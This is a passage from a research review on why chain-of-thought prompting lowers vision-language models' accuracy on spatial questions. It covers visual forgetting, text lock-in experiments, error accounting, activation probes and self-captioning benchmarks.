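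Zhang separated the two by checking what closed models wrote about gray images as well as which option they chose. He asked about overlapping shapes and offered only "yes" or "no" as answers. Five of the six models said in at least 99.3% of replies that the shapes were absent, and then answered "no". Gemini 4 Argon described faint shapes and a depth order in 9.3% of replies on one set and 17.3% on another. It named the shape in front in the original drawing in 19 of those 40 replies, about what chance would give.

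These tests show what models do when the picture is useless, so they are weaker evidence of what models do with a real picture. Language priors can't be the whole explanation, because CoT lowers most open models' accuracy on Zhang's drawings of overlapping shapes, where the letters F and K give no clue about which shape is in front.

### Errors in reasoning about video

Li and colleagues looked for the same problem in reasoning about real footage. They took the wrong answers that eight models gave with thinking mode on and had GPT-5.4 sort the reasoning behind each into five classes.

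| Error class | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| No conclusion | The reasoning never reached an answer letter |
| Non-visual | The model relied on general expectations and cited nothing visible |
| Visual content | The model asserted a spatial relation that the frames do not show |
| Direction | The model had the right objects but swapped left and right, or front and back |
| Temporal binding | The model had the right object but the wrong moment or visit |

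Non-visual and visual-content errors together made up 60–80% of the wrong reasoning traces from GLM-4.6V-Flash, Qwen3-VL and InternVL-3.5. The Qwen3.5 models instead failed mostly by running out of tokens.

Some model families relied on expectations more than others. On questions that require a map of the whole explored area, 69–85% of the wrong traces from GLM-4.6V-Flash and Qwen3-VL were non-visual, compared with at most 18% for InternVL-3.5. InternVL-3.5 more often reversed compass directions when trying to work them out, which happened in 27–30% of its wrong traces. Temporal-binding errors averaged 28.5% on questions about things that had left the view, and were at most 5.6% for any model on any other kind of question.

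GPT-5.4's labels are reasonably reliable. Two of the paper's authors relabeled 120 traces without seeing its labels and agreed with each other on 103. GPT-5.4's label matched theirs on 84 of those. But GPT-5.4 was given only four to six frames per question, while the models were given 128, so it may have marked some claims as false that were true of frames it wasn't given.

The analysis also can't show that reasoning caused the errors, because it covers only wrong answers and a model that answers directly produces no reasoning trace to compare. Its counts of error types therefore can't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that CoT amplifies spatial errors when the stream does not support it.

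Their benchmark gives a rough measure of how well a model can answer from the text alone. GPT-5.4 scored 37.1% when given the question and options without the video, compared with 31.3% for random guessing, even though the annotators had revised questions that a text-only model could solve. That 5.8-point margin over guessing is about the same as the largest ones on gray images.

### The case for visual forgetting

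The term visual forgetting comes from Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*. They point out that a model reasoning about a geometry problem keeps restating phrases such as "triangle ABC", which keeps the wording of the problem near the end of the sequence. The image appears only once, at the start, and gets further from the end with every new sentence.

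They tested the idea on QVQ-72B, an early open reasoning model, using mathematics problems with figures. They let the model reason normally and divided its output into eight equal parts. Then they kept the first few parts, deleted the image and had the model finish. They left out the 30.9% of problems that the model could solve from the text alone.

The model scored 43.1% with the image present throughout and 40.9% when Sun and colleagues removed it halfway through. Removing it early lowered the score by about 20 points. They also found that the model's attention to image tokens faded after roughly the first fifth of the output.

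A model that has already copied the lengths and angles from a figure into its text can finish the algebra without the figure, which could explain the small loss at the halfway point. The result shows that the second half of the reasoning depended little on the image, but it doesn't show that this did any harm.

The drop in attention to the image is also hard to interpret. At each step the attention weights add up to one, so the image's share can shrink simply because there is more text to attend to.

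Their remedy, Take-along Visual Conditioning, shows the model the image again. In training, they inserted the image tokens a second time at the midpoint of long worked solutions, after a sentence such as "Let me see the image again." At test time, they compressed the image tokens before reinserting them, to leave more room for the reasoning. The resulting models beat the previous best by an average of 3.4 points on five mathematics benchmarks. That figure does not isolate the effect of showing the image again, because the models also trained on about 200,000 new long solutions.

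Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence of harm in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*. They interrupted three reasoning-tuned models, including Vision-R1 and R1-Onevision, at commas, periods and line breaks in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning, leveled off and then fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which test general image understanding, it fell more than 2 points from its peak, almost canceling the benefit of reasoning.

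GPT-5 then sorted Vision-R1's errors by cause. It attributed 55.23% to misperceiving the image and 33.05% to faulty logic. Tian and colleagues report that 32.35% of the perception errors were recoverable, meaning the model gave the right answer at some earlier stopping point. Their introduction says a majority of perception errors were recoverable, which would be true if 32.35% were a share of all errors. They call this a loose measure. A model that gets several chances to answer will sometimes be right by luck, so the share would need to be compared with how often correct answers turned wrong when the model was interrupted.

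Researchers also tried two remedies that need no training: inserting the image again at four evenly spaced points in the reasoning, and inserting a sentence such as "I have to look back." Both sharply increased attention to the image. Reinserting the image raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning, and the added sentence helped less. The gain from reinserting the image is better evidence than the attention measurements, because renewed access to the image was the only change.

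### Filler text and a second look

If forgetting comes from the growing distance between the image and the answer, any text of the same length should cause it. Zhang's neutral filler therefore tests this explanation as well as the answer format. The filler was sentences about the history of papermaking, cut to the same number of tokens as each model's own reasoning. The figures below are for the version that collected the answer in a new turn.

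In another test, Zhang kept the real reasoning and showed the image again right before the model answered. If the model had lost access to the image, this should have restored it. The first two columns of the table give the change in points from direct answering, and the last gives the change from CoT alone.

| Model | CoT | Filler of the same length | Image shown again after CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
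| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | −8.8 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −3.9 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | −5.1 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | −9.2 | −2.3 | +0.8 |
| Molmo-7B-D | −1.7 | −0.1 | not run |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −3.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | −1.4 | 0.0 | not run |
| InternVL3.5-8B | +2.5 | +0.7 | +0.1 |

Phi-3.5-Vision was the only model that lost more than a point with filler, about a quarter of its loss with CoT. Showing the image again recovered at most 0.8 points, and repeating the question along with the image recovered at most 1.5.

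Another of Zhang's experiments seems at first to support the idea that models forget the image. On questions about overlapping shapes, he blocked the model's text from attending to the image tokens. This changed 27–54% of answers, depending on the model, when the models answered directly, but only 2–9% when they were given their own reasoning with the concluding sentence removed. So the answer largely stops depending on the image after the model has reasoned, and that reasoning averages between 51 and 218 tokens in these models.

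The reasoning makes a difference because it contains statements about the scene, and the model can answer from those instead of the picture. Its length is not the reason. After the same number of filler tokens about papermaking, the models still answered about as accurately as before, which they could not have done without using the image.

### Short and long reasoning

Zhang's controls make forgetting the image an unlikely cause of the accuracy losses from short step-by-step prompts in open models. However, he tested only short reasoning. He capped prompted reasoning at 512 tokens, and the traces of the one reasoning-tuned model in these tests averaged 307. The evidence for forgetting comes mostly from reasoning models that write thousands of tokens.

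The studies of long and short reasoning also differ in when they showed the model the image again. Tian and colleagues reinserted it during reasoning, so that later steps could use it. Zhang showed it after the reasoning was complete, when the text might already contain a false statement about the scene. Showing the image again may help more before the model has written such a statement.

Interrupting a model's reasoning early can't show whether the model lost track of the image or wrote something false and then followed it. Either could explain an answer that is right halfway through and wrong at the end.

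It remains plausible that models forget the image during long reasoning traces, and Tian and colleagues and *Remember-R1* (2026) both propose training methods that reward a model for continuing to use the image. But the measured effects are small, 1.5 to about 2 points, and come from mathematics, logic and general image questions. Thinking likewise reduced the accuracy of Li and colleagues' models only slightly on spatial questions about video when the answer was in view.

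## How a written sentence replaces the image

When open models lose accuracy under short step-by-step prompts, the most likely cause is what they write, because neither the length of the reasoning nor lost access to the image explains most of the loss. Zhang argues that a step-by-step prompt leads the model to describe a spatial relation in words and then copy its answer from that description instead of reading it from the image, so its accuracy depends on how good the description is.

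He divides the process into three stages. First, the model writes a spatial relation, which may be false even when the model's direct answer is right. Next, the answer follows the written relation even if the image contradicts it, an effect called text lock-in. Finally, the model has to match the relation to the question, and it can fail at this even when the relation is true.

### Finding the sentence where the answer changes

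To find where an answer changes during reasoning, Zhang cuts the text off after each sentence and takes the more probable option letter as the model's answer at that point, as he does for direct answers. He calls this a forced readout.

The study focused mainly on losses, the questions that a model answers correctly without CoT but incorrectly with it. In most losses, the model's reply contains a commit sentence, after which the probability of the correct option drops below 0.5 and stays there. In one reply from Qwen3-VL-8B, the probability fell from 0.85 to 0.00 over a single sentence.

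Zhang identifies the commit sentence by the drop in the correct option's probability, so the drop itself is not a finding. Across seven open models of up to eight billion parameters, the correct option still had an average probability of 0.73 two to three sentences earlier, so the reasoning did not lower it gradually. Depending on the model, 69% to 89% of commit sentences contained a spatial relation, which is 10 to 32 percentage points more than expected from sentences at the same positions.

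Many of these relations were false. Zhang had two closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, compare sentences with the image. On Synthetic Depth, his set of drawings in which the front shape is also the larger one, the judges found that 184 of 209 commit sentences (88%) contradicted the picture, compared with 19 of 203 similar sentences (9%) from replies that ended correctly. Zhang checked 30 sentences and agreed with the judges on 23 of the 24 where both had reached a clear verdict. This check was small and done by the paper's only author, but a modest error rate in the judges could not explain so large a gap.

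### Writing a false relation

Zhang then sorted all 3,014 losses from three sets of drawings: the 431 Synthetic Depth drawings with a clearly visible overlap, 800 questions on his twins, and his 1,600 questions balanced for size and height (the cue set). For each loss, he removed the model's concluding sentence and had the judges identify the last relation in what was left.

| Model | Losses | False relation (%) | True relation, wrong answer (%) | No relation (%) |
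|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 470 | 66 | 7 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 365 | 64 | 22 | 15 |
| InternVL3-8B | 449 | 52 | 23 | 25 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 539 | 38 | 28 | 34 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 541 | 23 | 61 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 473 | 96 | 2 | 2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 177 | 83 | 6 | 11 |
| All seven | 3,014 | 57 | 24 | 20 |

The most common ending, at 57%, was a false relation, and the most common kind of false relation was a misreading of the overlap. About 70% of the false relations favored the shape the question asked about. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B described the same hexagon as on top in both versions of a drawing and answered yes both times.

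The same models also corrected 2,502 wrong direct answers on these sets when they wrote out their reasoning. Three quarters of those replies ended in a true spatial relation. Writing therefore removes some errors and adds others, and whether accuracy rises or falls depends on which visual cues the model was using before it wrote.

Many of the models had been using height on the page to judge depth. On the cue set, four of the seven named the lower shape as closer in 85–96% of their direct answers. Zhang estimated how strongly each cue affected the answer by fitting a statistical model to the responses. A cue effect of 100 points means the model always puts the shape favored by that cue in front, 0 means the cue has no effect, and a negative value means the model tends to put the other shape in front. He computed the effect for the direct answer, the last written relation and the final answer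 after CoT.

| Model | Height: direct → written → final | Occlusion: direct → written → final |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92.4 → 18.8 → 43.5 | 4.3 → 12.2 → 6.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.2 → −4.6 → 16.1 | 28.0 → 53.8 → 41.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.0 → −19.4 → −16.2 | 56.5 → 59.2 → 55.2 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 14.6 → 0.5 → 9.1 | 75.5 → 86.6 → 51.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0 → −12.4 → −12.2 | 92.7 → 81.2 → 81.1 |

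Writing out spatial relations weakened the "lower is closer" shortcut in all 13 open models that Zhang tested. The shortcut is wrong half the time on the cue set, so dropping it can only help. InternVL3-8B relied on it heavily, and its written relations followed the actual overlap about twice as much as its direct answers did. Qwen3-VL-32B used the shortcut almost not at all. Its direct answers already followed the overlap nearly perfectly, and its answers got worse when it wrote out the relations.

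Zhang tested whether writing only makes answers noisier, which would weaken every cue by the same proportion. He rejected this explanation for all nine models for which he had judged relations, because height lost much more of its influence than a common factor would allow.

A model that stops using a shortcut loses accuracy where the shortcut is usually right. Zhang interprets the drop in accuracy with CoT on Synthetic Depth as the loss of a valid cue. Size and overlap nearly always agree in these drawings, so the results can't show which cue was lost. Height is a useful cue in ordinary photographs, so a model that relies on it less when it writes out its reasoning could lose accuracy for the same reason, although Zhang did not measure cue effects on photographs.

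### The answer follows the text

Zhang tests whether the image still affects a model's answer once the model has written its reasoning. Agreement between the answer and the reasoning is not itself a fault, since a careful reasoner's answer would also agree with its reasoning. Zhang therefore takes the reasoning a model wrote about one picture, removes the concluding sentence, and holds the rest fixed. He then shows the model either the original picture or an altered one with the opposite correct answer, and takes a forced readout.

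Suppose a photograph shows flowers to the left of a plate of mandarins, and the model has written that the flowers are on the left. Zhang mirrors the photograph, which puts the flowers on the right, and leaves the text unchanged. If the model still answers that the flowers are on the left, it is relying on its text instead of checking the picture.

The image effect is how often the model gives the original image's correct answer when it sees the original, minus how often it gives that answer when it sees the altered version. At 100 points the answer always follows the image, and at 0 the image makes no difference. The table shows the effect when the model answers directly and when its own reasoning is held fixed.

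| Model | Drawings with the front shape swapped | Mirrored photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.0 → 2.0 | 48.3 → 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.0 → 3.9 | 77.5 → 0.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.8 → 5.0 | 82.8 → 3.3 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 26.8 → 4.4 | 55.6 → 1.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.5 → 8.9 | 55.6 → 3.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.3 → 8.4 | 86.1 → 1.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 13.3 → 2.0 | 81.5 → 10.6 |

On the 151 photographs, mirroring the image moved the answer by an average of 69.6 points when the models answered directly and by 3.4 points when their reasoning was already written. The photographs are better evidence than the drawings, because several models barely used the image when shown a drawing. In 125 cases, the spatial relation written in the reasoning was false for the original photograph, and no model used the image to correct it.

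Zhang found the same pattern when he cut objects out of photographs, pasted two of them onto a natural background so that they overlapped, and swapped which one was on top. With the reasoning held fixed, the average image effect fell from 20.5 to 3.0 points. He recorded his predictions and decision rules for both photographic tests before running them, but in a private file rather than a public registry.

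The size of the effect depends on how much of the conclusion Zhang removes from the reasoning. On the drawings, Qwen3-VL-32B's image effect was 92.8 points when it answered directly and 0.1 when its reasoning was fixed. The effect rose to 24.2 when Zhang also removed clauses in the middle of sentences that gave away the conclusion, so part of that model's near-total lock-in came from leftover statements of the answer. The image still mattered far less than in direct answering, and six of the eight models he checked this way changed by about 5 points or less.

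Lock-in also develops over a few sentences. On questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly both ways, swapping the picture moved the readout by 47.1 points just before the model wrote its first true relation, 26.9 points just after, and 7.8 points two sentences later.

Blocking parts of the input also suggests that the model relies more on the written relation than on the image. When Zhang stopped the answer step from attending to the last written relation, 10–24% of answers on overlapping shapes changed, 1.9 to 11 times as many as when he blocked the image.

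He also tested whether models would accept a supplied conclusion. After a model's trimmed reasoning, he added a sentence giving either the right or the wrong option as the answer. Four of the seven models copied the added conclusion almost regardless of whether it was right. The other three often rejected wrong conclusions, but mostly by comparing them with their own earlier text. When that text came from a reply that had reached a wrong answer, these three were more likely to accept the wrong conclusion than the right one.

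### Editing the first claim

If the answer depends on the written relation, changing the relation should change the answer. Zhang took the first sentence in which a model named both shapes and wrote which was in front or on top, and replaced it with either a neutral sentence or the true relation. The model then continued from there and answered. The table shows accuracy on the questions where he found such a sentence.

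| Model | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | First claim made neutral (%) | First claim made true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 69.4 | 54.4 | 57.9 | 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0 | 67.1 | 65.7 | 95.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77.6 | 67.0 | 65.0 | 97.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65.1 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 100.0 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 91.2 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.1 | 68.5 | 70.4 | 98.4 |

When given a true first claim, five of the six models beat direct answering by 14 to 35 points. This shows that the models can use a correct relation well when they have one, but it is not a remedy, because whoever inserts the relation must already know the answer. Zhang inserted true and false first claims for the larger Qwen3-VL-32B on the cue set. Its accuracy was 96.4% when answering directly, 99.2% with true claims, and 17.6% with false ones.

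Deleting the claim left accuracy within 3.5 points of ordinary CoT, because the models wrote a new claim and made errors at about the same rate. Inserting the true relation works by changing what the model writes next. When Zhang inserted it into finished replies to lost questions and left the later sentences unchanged, accuracy was between 0% and 16.5%.

### A true relation and a wrong answer

Molmo-7B-D is the exception in the table because it scored 12.3 points below direct answering even when its first claim was true. It wrote a true relation and then answered wrongly in 61% of its losses, the highest share of any model, compared with 24% across all seven models.

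Most of these errors come from converse questions, such as "Is K behind F?" when the model has written "F is in front of K". When the written relation was true, the models' conclusions were wrong on 29.5% of converse questions, compared with 2.4% of questions that used the same wording as the relation. InternVL3-8B and Phi-3.5-Vision got about half of the converse questions wrong.

Zhang tested this in Molmo-7B-D by inserting the true claim "F is in front of K" and varying the question. The model answered 99.0% of questions correctly when they repeated the claim and 96.3% when they negated it. When asked "Is K behind F?", which means the same thing as the claim, it scored 17.1%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It probably treated "behind" in the question as contradicting "in front" in the claim, though Zhang did not test that explanation separately.

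These errors come more from language than from vision. In 696 of the 717, the model had already written the wrong answer in the concluding sentence that Zhang removed, so it went wrong in its reasoning, before it chose a letter.

### The accounting

Because the answer usually follows the written relation, Zhang can split the effect of CoT into two parts. The split applies to questions with two options, and only to those on which the model wrote a relation. On these questions, four quantities matter:

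| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *D* | Accuracy of the model's direct answers |
| *W* | Accuracy of the last written relation, with the conclusion removed |
| *aT* | How often the final answer agrees with the written relation when the relation is true |
| *aF* | How often the final answer agrees with the written relation when the relation is false |

After CoT, the model can be right in two ways. It can write a true relation and follow it, which happens on a share *aT* × *W* of the questions. Or it can write a false relation and answer against it, which happens on a share (1 − *aF*)(1 − *W*). With only two options, going against a false relation always gives the right answer. Adding the two shares gives the accuracy after CoT:

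*CoT* = *aT* × *W* + (1 − *aF*)(1 − *W*)

Subtracting *D* and rearranging gives

*CoT* − *D* = *x* + *A*, where *x* = *W* − *D* and *A* = (1 − *aF*)(1 − *W*) − (1 − *aT*)*W*.

The term *x* is the gain or loss from writing, which is the accuracy of the written relation minus that of the direct answer. The term *A* is the gain or loss at the answer step. It adds the questions the model answers correctly despite writing a false relation and subtracts those it answers incorrectly despite writing a true one. If the answer always followed the relation, *aT* and *aF* would both be 1, *A* would be 0, and CoT's whole effect would be *W* − *D*.

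Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy loss on Synthetic Depth comes almost entirely from writing less accurate relations (61.5% correct) than its direct answers (83.0%), so *x* is −21.5 points. The model nearly always followed the relation it wrote, whether that relation was right (*aT* = 1.00) or wrong (*aF* = 0.98), so *A* = 0.02 × 0.385 − 0 × 0.615, or about +0.8 points. Together, *x* and *A* give a loss of about 20.7 points. The measured loss was 20.2 points over all questions, including the 3% on which the model wrote no relation.

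Molmo-7B-D shows the opposite on the cue set. Its written relations were right 93.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for its direct answers, a gain of *x* = +4.9 points. But *aT* was 0.79 and *aF* was 0.71, so *A* = 0.29 × 0.07 − 0.21 × 0.93 = −17.5 points. The total change in accuracy was −12.6 points, because the model answered wrongly after 21% of its true statements.

Molmo-7B-D's measured loss over the whole cue set was 13.1 points, slightly more than the formula gives. It wrote no usable relation on about 12% of the questions, and the figures imply a loss of roughly 18 points on those. The formula can't explain such losses, which matter most for models that often reason without naming a relation. Phi-3.5-Vision, for example, named one on only 57% of the Synthetic Depth questions.

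### How much the accounting explains

The formula is true by definition, so its adding up is not evidence for anything. Zhang also plotted the change in accuracy against *x* for seven models on three sets of drawings and found a correlation of 0.93. Much of that correlation is automatic, because both quantities subtract *D*. When he randomly shuffled the written-relation accuracies within each set, the correlation was still 0.72.

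The main evidence is the measured values of *aT* and *aF*, especially on photographs. On depth questions from CV-Bench and BLINK, the final answer agreed with a true relation 93–100% of the time. It agreed with a false one at least 90% of the time in 12 of 13 model-benchmark combinations. The answer step therefore lowers accuracy very little on these questions, and the effect of CoT is close to *W* − *D*. Predicting the change in accuracy from *W* − *D* alone gave an average error of 1.3 points, compared with 6.5 for predicting no change.

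In 11 of those 13 combinations, the written relation was less accurate than the direct answer. The most extreme case was Phi-3.5-Vision, which lost 23 points on CV-Bench depth questions. Its written relations were right only 53.8% of the time, and its final answers almost always followed them.

The same comparison explains why some models improve on the cue set. In the three larger or reasoning-tuned models that improved, written relations were more accurate than direct answers, by 8.4 points in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, 6.5 in MiMo-VL-7B-RL and 9.9 in InternVL3.5-38B. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which lost accuracy on the cue set, written relations were 3.4 points less accurate than direct answers.

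Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with two options, and most of it from questions about which of two things is in front. With four options, an answer that doesn't follow a false relation can still be wrong, so the formula for *A* no longer holds. The mirrored photographs cover left/right questions, but Zhang did not run image swaps on questions about measurements, routes or layouts. On VSI-Bench and MindCube, six models followed their own false written claims 88–96% of the time, which suggests that text lock-in extends to questions about several images.

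The reasoning in these tests is also short. A model that writes thousands of tokens can state a relation, express doubt about it and restate it, so the last relation it states may matter less. Even with fixed text, three of the six closed models followed the swapped image, so lock-in is not universal.

### What the model still encodes

A model that writes "K is in front of F" when F is in front may have misperceived the drawing, or it may have encoded the right information but failed to express it. Zhang examined this with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer. He trained it to identify which shape was really in front from the activations at the word that names the relation, such as "front".

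A probe could score well here just by detecting which relation the model was writing. To prevent this, Zhang trained and tested the probe only among sentences that made the same claim, some of them true and some false. The probe recovered the true order with a balanced accuracy of 0.88 to 0.93 in three models and 0.82 in Qwen3-VL-32B, where chance is 0.5. The models thus still represented the correct order while writing the wrong one.

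The probe's finding does not show that the model was using the information, because a probe can detect a trace of the image that does not affect the model's choice of words. When Zhang pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found, accuracy did not improve overall.

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, studied when such a trace affects the answer. They asked ten open models to choose which quarter of a photograph contained an object. For each quarter, they averaged the model's activations at the word for the object. While the model processed a new question, they added a multiple of the difference between two of these averages to its activations. If the model uses this code for position, its answer should move toward the target quarter. They counted how often this happened and subtracted how often it happened after a random change of the same size.

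When the prompt asked for only a letter, the change affected the answer in all ten models, but only when made in the middle or later layers. In Janus-Pro-7B, the most responsive model, the answer moved to the target quarter 32.5 percentage points more often than with a random change. The position code was available several layers earlier, so a model can encode where something is before that information can influence what it writes.

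With "Let's think step by step" in the prompt, the effect fell to 0.6 points or less in eight of the ten models. It remained in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (12.0 points) and weakly in InternVL2.5-8B (4.2). A prompt that asked the model to describe where it saw the object brought the effect back in all ten. The wording of the prompt seems to matter, since both prompts call for reasoning before the answer and that requirement alone can't explain why the effect disappeared.

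There are two reasons to doubt that this causes the false relations in Zhang's data. First, Wang and Xu read the option letters immediately after the prompt, when a model told to think step by step would normally begin its reasoning instead of choosing a letter. When they let three models reason first and repeated the test just before the answer, the change did raise the target letter's score. Second, steering this way lowered the accuracy of complete CoT replies by 13 to 16 points in three models that had answered reasonably well.

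Their intervention is also strong, at five times the average difference between positions, so it can affect an answer that the ordinary signal would not. An effect on the next letter does not always carry over to the full reply, since Janus-Pro-7B responded most to the intervention, yet its full replies were no more or less accurate. The two studies agree on the narrower point that open models encode spatial facts that their answers do not reliably reflect. Neither establishes why a model chooses the wrong word when the right relation is available.

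### Verbal overshadowing

People show a similar effect, called verbal overshadowing. In 1990 the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed that people who described a face in words were worse at recognizing it afterwards than people who did not. Researchers have also found the effect with other things that are hard to put into words, but not with spoken statements or logical problems.

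Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested whether CoT also harms models on tasks like this. They generated 500 face-recognition problems. In each, a model saw one face and had to find the same person among five candidates, all of whom matched the same description of race, age, hair and eyes, so words alone could not identify the right one. CoT lowered the scores of all six models, and five of the drops were significant. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 97.8% to 94.8%.

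Zhang cites verbal overshadowing as a parallel to his own results. In both cases, putting a judgment into words makes it worse, but the mechanism is probably different. Words describe faces poorly, so even an accurate description omits details that matter. A sentence like "F is in front of K" contains everything needed to answer the question. The model goes wrong on Zhang's drawings because the sentence is false or because it misapplies the sentence.

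Liu and colleagues also included one spatial task, which showed no clear effect. The models saw two cups of different widths, one of them holding water, and had to choose how much water the other would need for the water in both to reach the rim at the same angle of tilt. People do better at this when they imagine the movement than when they reason in words. CoT changed the five models' scores by −8 to +2 points, and none of the changes was significant. The test could have missed a moderate loss, because it had only 100 problems and the models scored between 31% and 42%, where guessing gives 25%. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have no experience of tilting cups for verbal reasoning to displace.

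## Describing the image in words first

Open models lose accuracy on spatial questions mainly because they write false relations and then follow them. One remedy, self-captioning, separates perception from reasoning. The model first describes the image in words, then answers from its own description, usually without using the image again. This requires language models to reason well about spatial facts given as text, and the VLM to include the right facts in its description. The evidence for the first condition is fairly strong, but the second holds only for some facts.

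### Reasoning about space in text

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, built SiT-Bench, a set of 3,892 questions about scenes described only in text. They took some scenes from photographs, floor plans and simulations, and converted others from existing visual benchmarks. The descriptions give directions, angles and distances in meters. The questions ask, for example, which way a car moved or how many objects appear across several overlapping views.

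They ran eight models with thinking mode off and on. Random choice scores 27.3% and people score 74.4%.

| Model | Input it can take | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Text | 34.7 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Text | 37.9 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Text | 37.1 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Text and images | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Text and images | 42.1 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Text and images | 45.9 | 51.1 |
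| InternVL3.5-4B | Text and images | 40.0 | 39.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Text and images | 43.3 | 46.4 |

Seven of the eight gained 3 to 8 points. Qwen3-VL-8B beat Qwen3-8B in both modes, so the VLMs did not reason worse in text than language models from the same family.

Thinking helped most on questions that require a change of viewpoint, where Qwen3-VL-32B's score rose from 30.8% to 59.5%. Its score also rose from 70.6% to 91.0% on questions about motion, but fell slightly on depth and distance, from 72.7% to 69.0%, and more on contact between hands and objects, from 45.3% to 33.5%. Reasoning also helps a model match objects across views. In one counting question, Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning included the possibility that a mixer in the middle of the north view was the one at the left of the east view.

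Guo and colleagues chose their questions in a way that favors this result. They left out questions about absolute measurements, such as an object's size, and used a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to remove questions that could not be answered from the description. People then reviewed the remaining questions. SiT-Bench therefore measures how well models reason when the text already contains the necessary facts, but a VLM's description of its own image may not contain them.

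Results are similar on grid puzzles, though models solve far fewer of them. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had models draw a line through a grid from start to end while obeying rules, such as passing through every dot or separating stones of different colors. The model reads the grid as text and chooses one move at a time. Qwen3-32B solved 10.6% of 500 puzzles with long written reasoning and 2.2% without it. A program that moves at random solves 2.4%, so the model needed the reasoning to do better than chance. People solve 98.0% of the puzzles.

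### The same content as text and as an image

In 2024, Jiayu Wang and colleagues released SpatialEval, a benchmark that presents maps, mazes and grids as text, as an image or as both. VLMs that saw the image often did worse than language models that read the text. In another 2024 study, *Zero-Shot Visual Reasoning by Vision-Language Models*, Aishik Nagar and colleagues gave the language model inside a VLM either the image's vectors or a written description of the scene. It was consistently more accurate with the description, by 18% on one dataset. Step-by-step prompting slightly improved the accuracy of the largest model they tried, GPT-3.5-Turbo, but lowered the accuracy of smaller ones.

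Those models are now old, but Kaesberg and colleagues found a similar gap in a newer one. Qwen3-VL-32B solved 10.2% of their puzzles from text alone, but 2.8% when they added a picture of the puzzle to the same text. The text still contained everything the model needed, so the picture must have interfered with its use of the text.

Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, found that the form of the marks in an image matters even when the model receives no typed text. He made fifteen 15 × 15 grids of filled and empty cells and drew each one twice, once with "#" for filled cells and dots for empty ones, and once with black and white squares. He asked three leading models of early 2026 to copy out each grid. The table gives their F1 scores for the filled cells, which combine the share of cells the model marked as filled that were filled with the share of filled cells it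 found.

| Model | Grid of characters (%) | Grid of squares (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4 | 29.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8 | 28.7 |

The scores for squares are close to chance. Claude marked an average of 45 cells per grid when 60 were filled, and marking 45 cells at random would score about 23%. Gridlines raised Claude's score by only 3 points.

On three of the grids, Levental also wrote a small 1 or 0 inside each square. Gemini then scored 85.7%, Claude 79.6% and ChatGPT 51.1%. Levental calls ChatGPT's score a decline from its result on plain squares, but his own figure for plain squares is lower, about 39%.

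He suggests that the models locate marks accurately when they can read them as characters, but place unlabeled shapes far less precisely. He inferred this from their answers, since he could not examine their internal workings. The sample is also small, with fifteen grids and one session per condition.

His result helps explain why researchers expected captions to work, since these models keep track of position best in words. It also shows a limit of captions, which can contain only what the model manages to read from the picture. All three models did badly at copying out a grid of squares, which is itself a way of describing an image in text.

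### Captions in place of images

*Caption This, Reason That* (Weng, Webb and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of self-captioning. It uses iWISDM, a program that generates an unlimited number of tasks about sequences of pictures. Each picture, or frame, is either blank or shows one or more everyday objects on a plain background. The objects come from eight categories, such as boats and chairs, and each appears at the top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right.

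In some tasks, the model must name an object's category or position. In others, it must judge whether two objects match, or remember an object across blank or irrelevant frames. The hardest tasks combine several steps. In one, the model must decide whether the objects in two frames have the same identity, and the next question depends on the answer.

Weng and colleagues compared four versions of the input:

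- In the baseline, the model sees the images, with a prompt that suggests CoT.
- With self-captions, the model first describes each image in a separate conversation. The descriptions then replace the images.
- In an interleaved version, each image stays in the prompt and its self-caption follows it.
- With true captions, correct descriptions from the program's own records replace the images.

The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy in the baseline and the change, in points, in the other three.

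| Task | Baseline (%) | Self-captions replace images | Self-captions beside images | True captions replace images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, perception | 44.33 | +28.67 | +10.17 | +55.00 |
| Location, memory | 42.22 | +26.89 | +17.07 | +47.39 |
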